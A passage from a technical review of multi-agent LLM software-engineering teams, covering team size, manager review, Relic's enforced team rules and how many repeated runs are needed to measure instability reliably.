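Differences between the managers may matter just as much. STORM's manager chose how many engineers to use and gave simple libraries such as cachetools only two, however many were available. CAID's manager could also leave engineers idle, but its prompt pushed it to keep them busy. STORM's manager also ran on a newer Claude model, which may have been better at dividing the work. Neither curve includes repeat runs, so chance results on a few libraries could have changed its shape. Running both systems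 on the same model, several times each with two, four and eight engineers, would help separate these explanations.

### Controlled studies of team size

A team of agents usually gets more computation than a single agent, which makes it hard to tell what the extra agents contribute. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) held the total budget constant across 260 combinations of model, task and team design. The models they tested ranged from small ones to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They published a journal version in 2026 as *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*.

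The kind of task mattered far more than whether a team was used. On financial research, where agents can look into regulation, company filings and operations separately, a team with a central coordinator raised the success rate from 34.9% to 63.1%. On planning tasks from Minecraft, where each step depends on the last, every team design did worse than a single agent, by 39% to 70%. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues, a single agent solved 52.2% and the four team designs solved between 44.4% and 51.1%. Each software result came from only 20 issues, so the smaller gaps could easily be due to chance.

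Teams under a fixed budget have to pay for their own coordination. Kim and colleagues estimated the total number of reasoning turns, T, for a team of n agents:

T = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

By this formula, going from two agents to four multiplies the turns by about 2.75. They conclude that each agent has too little left for its own reasoning once a team exceeds three or four agents. The formula combines different kinds of team, though. Three agents averaged 11.4 turns when they worked independently and 26.1 when they debated. The conclusion also doesn't transfer directly to CAID or STORM, where each added engineer had its own iteration budget.

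A separate test with one to nine agents found no single best team size. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven, while Gemini 2.5 Pro gained little beyond five under a central coordinator.

Kim and colleagues also propose that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time. The evidence for this threshold is weaker than it looks because it relies on an interaction between the single agent's score and team size, which they treat as only a directional pattern after accounting for having just six benchmarks. The finding that teams tend to do well on tasks a single agent already does well holds up better. CAID and STORM, when run with Claude, also beat single agents that were already above the threshold on the libraries. Those teams had larger budgets, so the threshold may mainly apply to teams that have to share one agent's budget.

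Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, tested teams of one to 32 agents on web applications, using a Kimi K2 model. The number of tokens per agent was lowest at around eight agents, which they call the empirical optimum. But tokens per agent can fall simply because each agent has less to do. Suppose a job needs F tokens of work and each pair of agents adds c tokens of coordination. The tokens per agent are then:

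F/n + c(n − 1)/2

If a team of n agents uses a fixed amount F plus c for each pair of agents, its total use is F + cn(n − 1)/2. Use per agent is lowest when n = √(2F/c), or eight agents if F = 32c, but total use is lowest with one agent. Total use also kept rising with team size in the experiment. Wu and colleagues didn't measure quality in this part of the study, so it doesn't show that eight agents produce the best software.

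They also recommend a central coordinator to limit the number of links between agents, but two agents with no link between them can still write incompatible code.

Results outside software are also mixed. In *CoCoBench* (2026), which tests planning for robots and other embodied agents, average success fell from 48.8% with two agents to 45.8% with three and 43.1% with four. In the information-sharing experiments of *More Capable, Less Cooperative*, increasing the number of agents from 10 to 20 generally raised total output for competent models, but GPT-5-mini's efficiency fell from 95.1% to 30.3%. *Scaling Teams or Scaling Time?* (2026) found that larger teams usually did better on 16 research tasks, but a team of five Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents overtook a team of seven after about the fifth task.

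### How much should the manager review?

A manager can catch some bad combinations by reviewing work before merging it, at the cost of time. Geng and Neubig compared three sets of instructions on eight of the Commit0-Lite libraries:

| Instructions | Tests passed | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| The manager reviews every engineer's work each round | 60.2% | 3,689 seconds |
| Engineers check their own work | 55.1% | 2,244 seconds |
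| Everyone prioritises speed | 54.0% | 1,909 seconds |

Manager review scored 5.1 points higher than self-checking but took 64% longer. Telling everyone to hurry saved only 15% of the time and lowered the score by about one point. On these figures, review is worth having when a faulty result would have serious consequences, while telling everyone to hurry has little effect on time or score.

The comparison is less reliable than it looks. Geng and Neubig describe self-checking as closest to the method in their main results, but on the same eight libraries those results average 39.0% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and less with the other two models. The Sonnet average is 16 points below the 55.1% in this comparison, a gap three times as large as the apparent benefit of manager review. They ran this test while developing CAID, so other settings may have differed. If the settings were the same, variation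 between runs could be large enough to hide the effect of review.

Review may also become harder to sustain as a team grows. If one manager has to inspect every branch, eight engineers create more waiting than four. Reviewing only changes to files that many other files depend on might keep much of the benefit, though Geng and Neubig didn't test this.

### Rules that outlast the agents

A team can also become unstable when its agents lose track of what they agreed. Suppose two engineers on the toy shop decide that any change to `parse_price` needs a test of `cart.py`. If a new agent replaces one of them, it won't know about the agreement. Summarising an agent's context can also erase the agreement. Geng and Neubig list items for CAID's summariser to keep, but agreements about testing aren't among them, so this one survives only if the summary happens to mention it.

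Relic, the rule-making system that Du and colleagues built, stores such agreements outside any agent's memory. An agent proposing a rule must state when it applies, which role is responsible and what evidence the agent in that role must provide. Relic then checks that visible evidence supports the proposal and that Relic can carry out the rule. Once the team approves the rule, Relic can, for example, block a merge until someone supplies a current test result. Agents can later amend or retire the rule. Because responsibility belongs to a role, a new reviewer inherits it from the previous one.

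After repeated failures where parts of a program met, an agent on the Relic team proposed a rule at step 12 requiring anyone who changed a public interface to compare it with the written specification and provide fresh test evidence. The team adopted the rule at step 21 and amended it twice. By the end of the run at step 336, the software had enforced it 211 times across 12 pull requests, 11 of which were eventually merged. Over the whole task, the Relic team accepted 118 patches and merged 76 pull requests, while a team without Relic accepted 168 patches but merged only two pull requests.

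Du and colleagues tested the system on ten software projects with three models, running each setup three times. Their main measure was the share of contracts completed, where a contract is a group of related acceptance tests that must all pass on the main branch:

| Setup | Contracts completed | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 8.2% | 3.4 million |
| Ordinary team of eight | 16.0% | 45.2 million |
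| Structured team without learned rules | 14.1% | 4.3 million |
| The same structured team with Relic | 19.8% | 7.3 million |

Relic scored 5.7 points higher than the matched team (95% interval 3.0 to 8.6). Relic used 70% more tokens, but for two of the models, Du and colleagues also stopped its runs once they had used as many tokens as the matched team, and Relic still scored 7.5 points higher.

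Enforcement seems to matter as well as memory. In a separate test with Claude Opus 4.6, completed contracts fell from 22.2% to 15.0% when the software stopped enforcing rules, even though agents could still propose, approve and read them. Enforced rules also did better than rules that were only written down in the earlier experiment with new agents, but the advantage was uncertain, with an interval of 0.7 to 15.6 points.

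These are improvements in average results, which can rise without runs becoming more consistent. Even with Relic, the teams left about four-fifths of the contracts incomplete. Across 60 runs, agents proposed 497 rules and kept 280 in sustained use. Du and colleagues found only 32 rules for which they could link another agent's use of the rule to changes in the shared work and an independently checked outcome. Enforcement also makes a bad rule more damaging, since every new agent has to follow it until the team retires it.

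### Measuring instability

An average from one run can't show how stable a team is. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) ran six agent configurations ten times each on SWE-bench Verified and found that single-run scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points. The standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points even at temperature 0, a setting meant to remove randomness from the model's choice of words. These were single agents on 500 tasks. A team's average on Commit0-Lite could easily vary more, because a team has more sources of variation and the benchmark has only 16 libraries.

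One method's lead over another can disappear when someone repeats the experiment. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a configuration that led another by 0.054 in one run, largely because of one task. The lead fell to 0.0035 on repetition, with a confidence interval that included zero. *SERA* (2026) ran 78 experimental conditions three times each and found that changing the random seed sometimes reversed which method looked best.

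The number of runs a team study needs depends on how much its average varies. Let σ be the standard deviation of that average between runs, and d the difference a researcher hopes to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, each system needs roughly this many runs:

R ≈ 15.7 × σ²/d²

With σ = 1.5, this gives about 9 runs for a two-point difference and 36 for a one-point difference. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites the same figures for coding agents on SWE-bench Verified.

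CAID's two minitorch runs imply a standard deviation of about 18 points on that library, which allows a very rough estimate of σ. If half of the 16 libraries varied that much and the others not at all, σ, the standard deviation of the average score across all 16, would be about 3 points. Detecting a six-point gain would then take about four runs of each system, and a three-point gain would take about 16. One four-engineer STORM run across all 16 libraries cost $292, so 16 such runs would cost about $4,700.

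Limited computing resources help explain why so few studies repeat their runs. *Silo-Bench* (2026), which tested teams of up to 100 agents, ran each configuration once for this reason. *EvoWeb* (2026), a benchmark of single agents on web applications, ran its tests three times for closed models but only once for open ones. Du and colleagues' three runs per setup are unusual among studies of coding teams. Geng and Neubig's significance tests compare results across libraries, so they can't separate differences between libraries from variation between repeated runs.

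Averages can hide unreliability even over many runs. Suppose one team always solves the same half of its tasks, while another has a 50% chance of solving any task on each attempt. Both average 50%, but they differ on pass^k, the chance of succeeding in all k attempts at a task. Over three attempts, pass^k is 50% for the first team and 12.5% for the second.

To find out where the variation comes from, researchers could save a manager's plan and run it several times, then do the same with other plans. The total variation in scores, Y, splits into two parts:

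Var(Y) = Var(average score of each plan) + average of Var(Y within a plan)

If the first part is larger, the manager's choices are the main problem. If the second is larger, engineers produce different results even with identical assignments, or the order in which their changes land matters. Geng and Neubig's minitorch runs differ in both plan and execution, so they don't show how much each contributes. Rerunning the worse plan with `autodiff.py` added would directly test their explanation.
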